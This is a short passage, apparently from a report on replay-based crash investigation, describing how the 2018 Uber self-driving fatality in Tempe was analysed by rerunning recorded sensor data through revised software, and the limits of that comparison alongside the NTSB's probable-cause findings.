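Investigators have used part of this method after a real crash. In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. From the car's data, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through a revised version of the software and told the board that this version would have recognised her 4.5 seconds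 before impact and started braking about half a second later.

This corresponds to the left-hand column of the replay table, where one recorded input is run through two versions of the software. It supports the finding that the original software was at fault and no attacker was involved. But Uber ran the comparison itself and had already changed the software in response to the crash, so the new version was not a neutral reference.

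The board's conclusion about responsibility also depended on evidence that replaying the software could not provide. The board gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.
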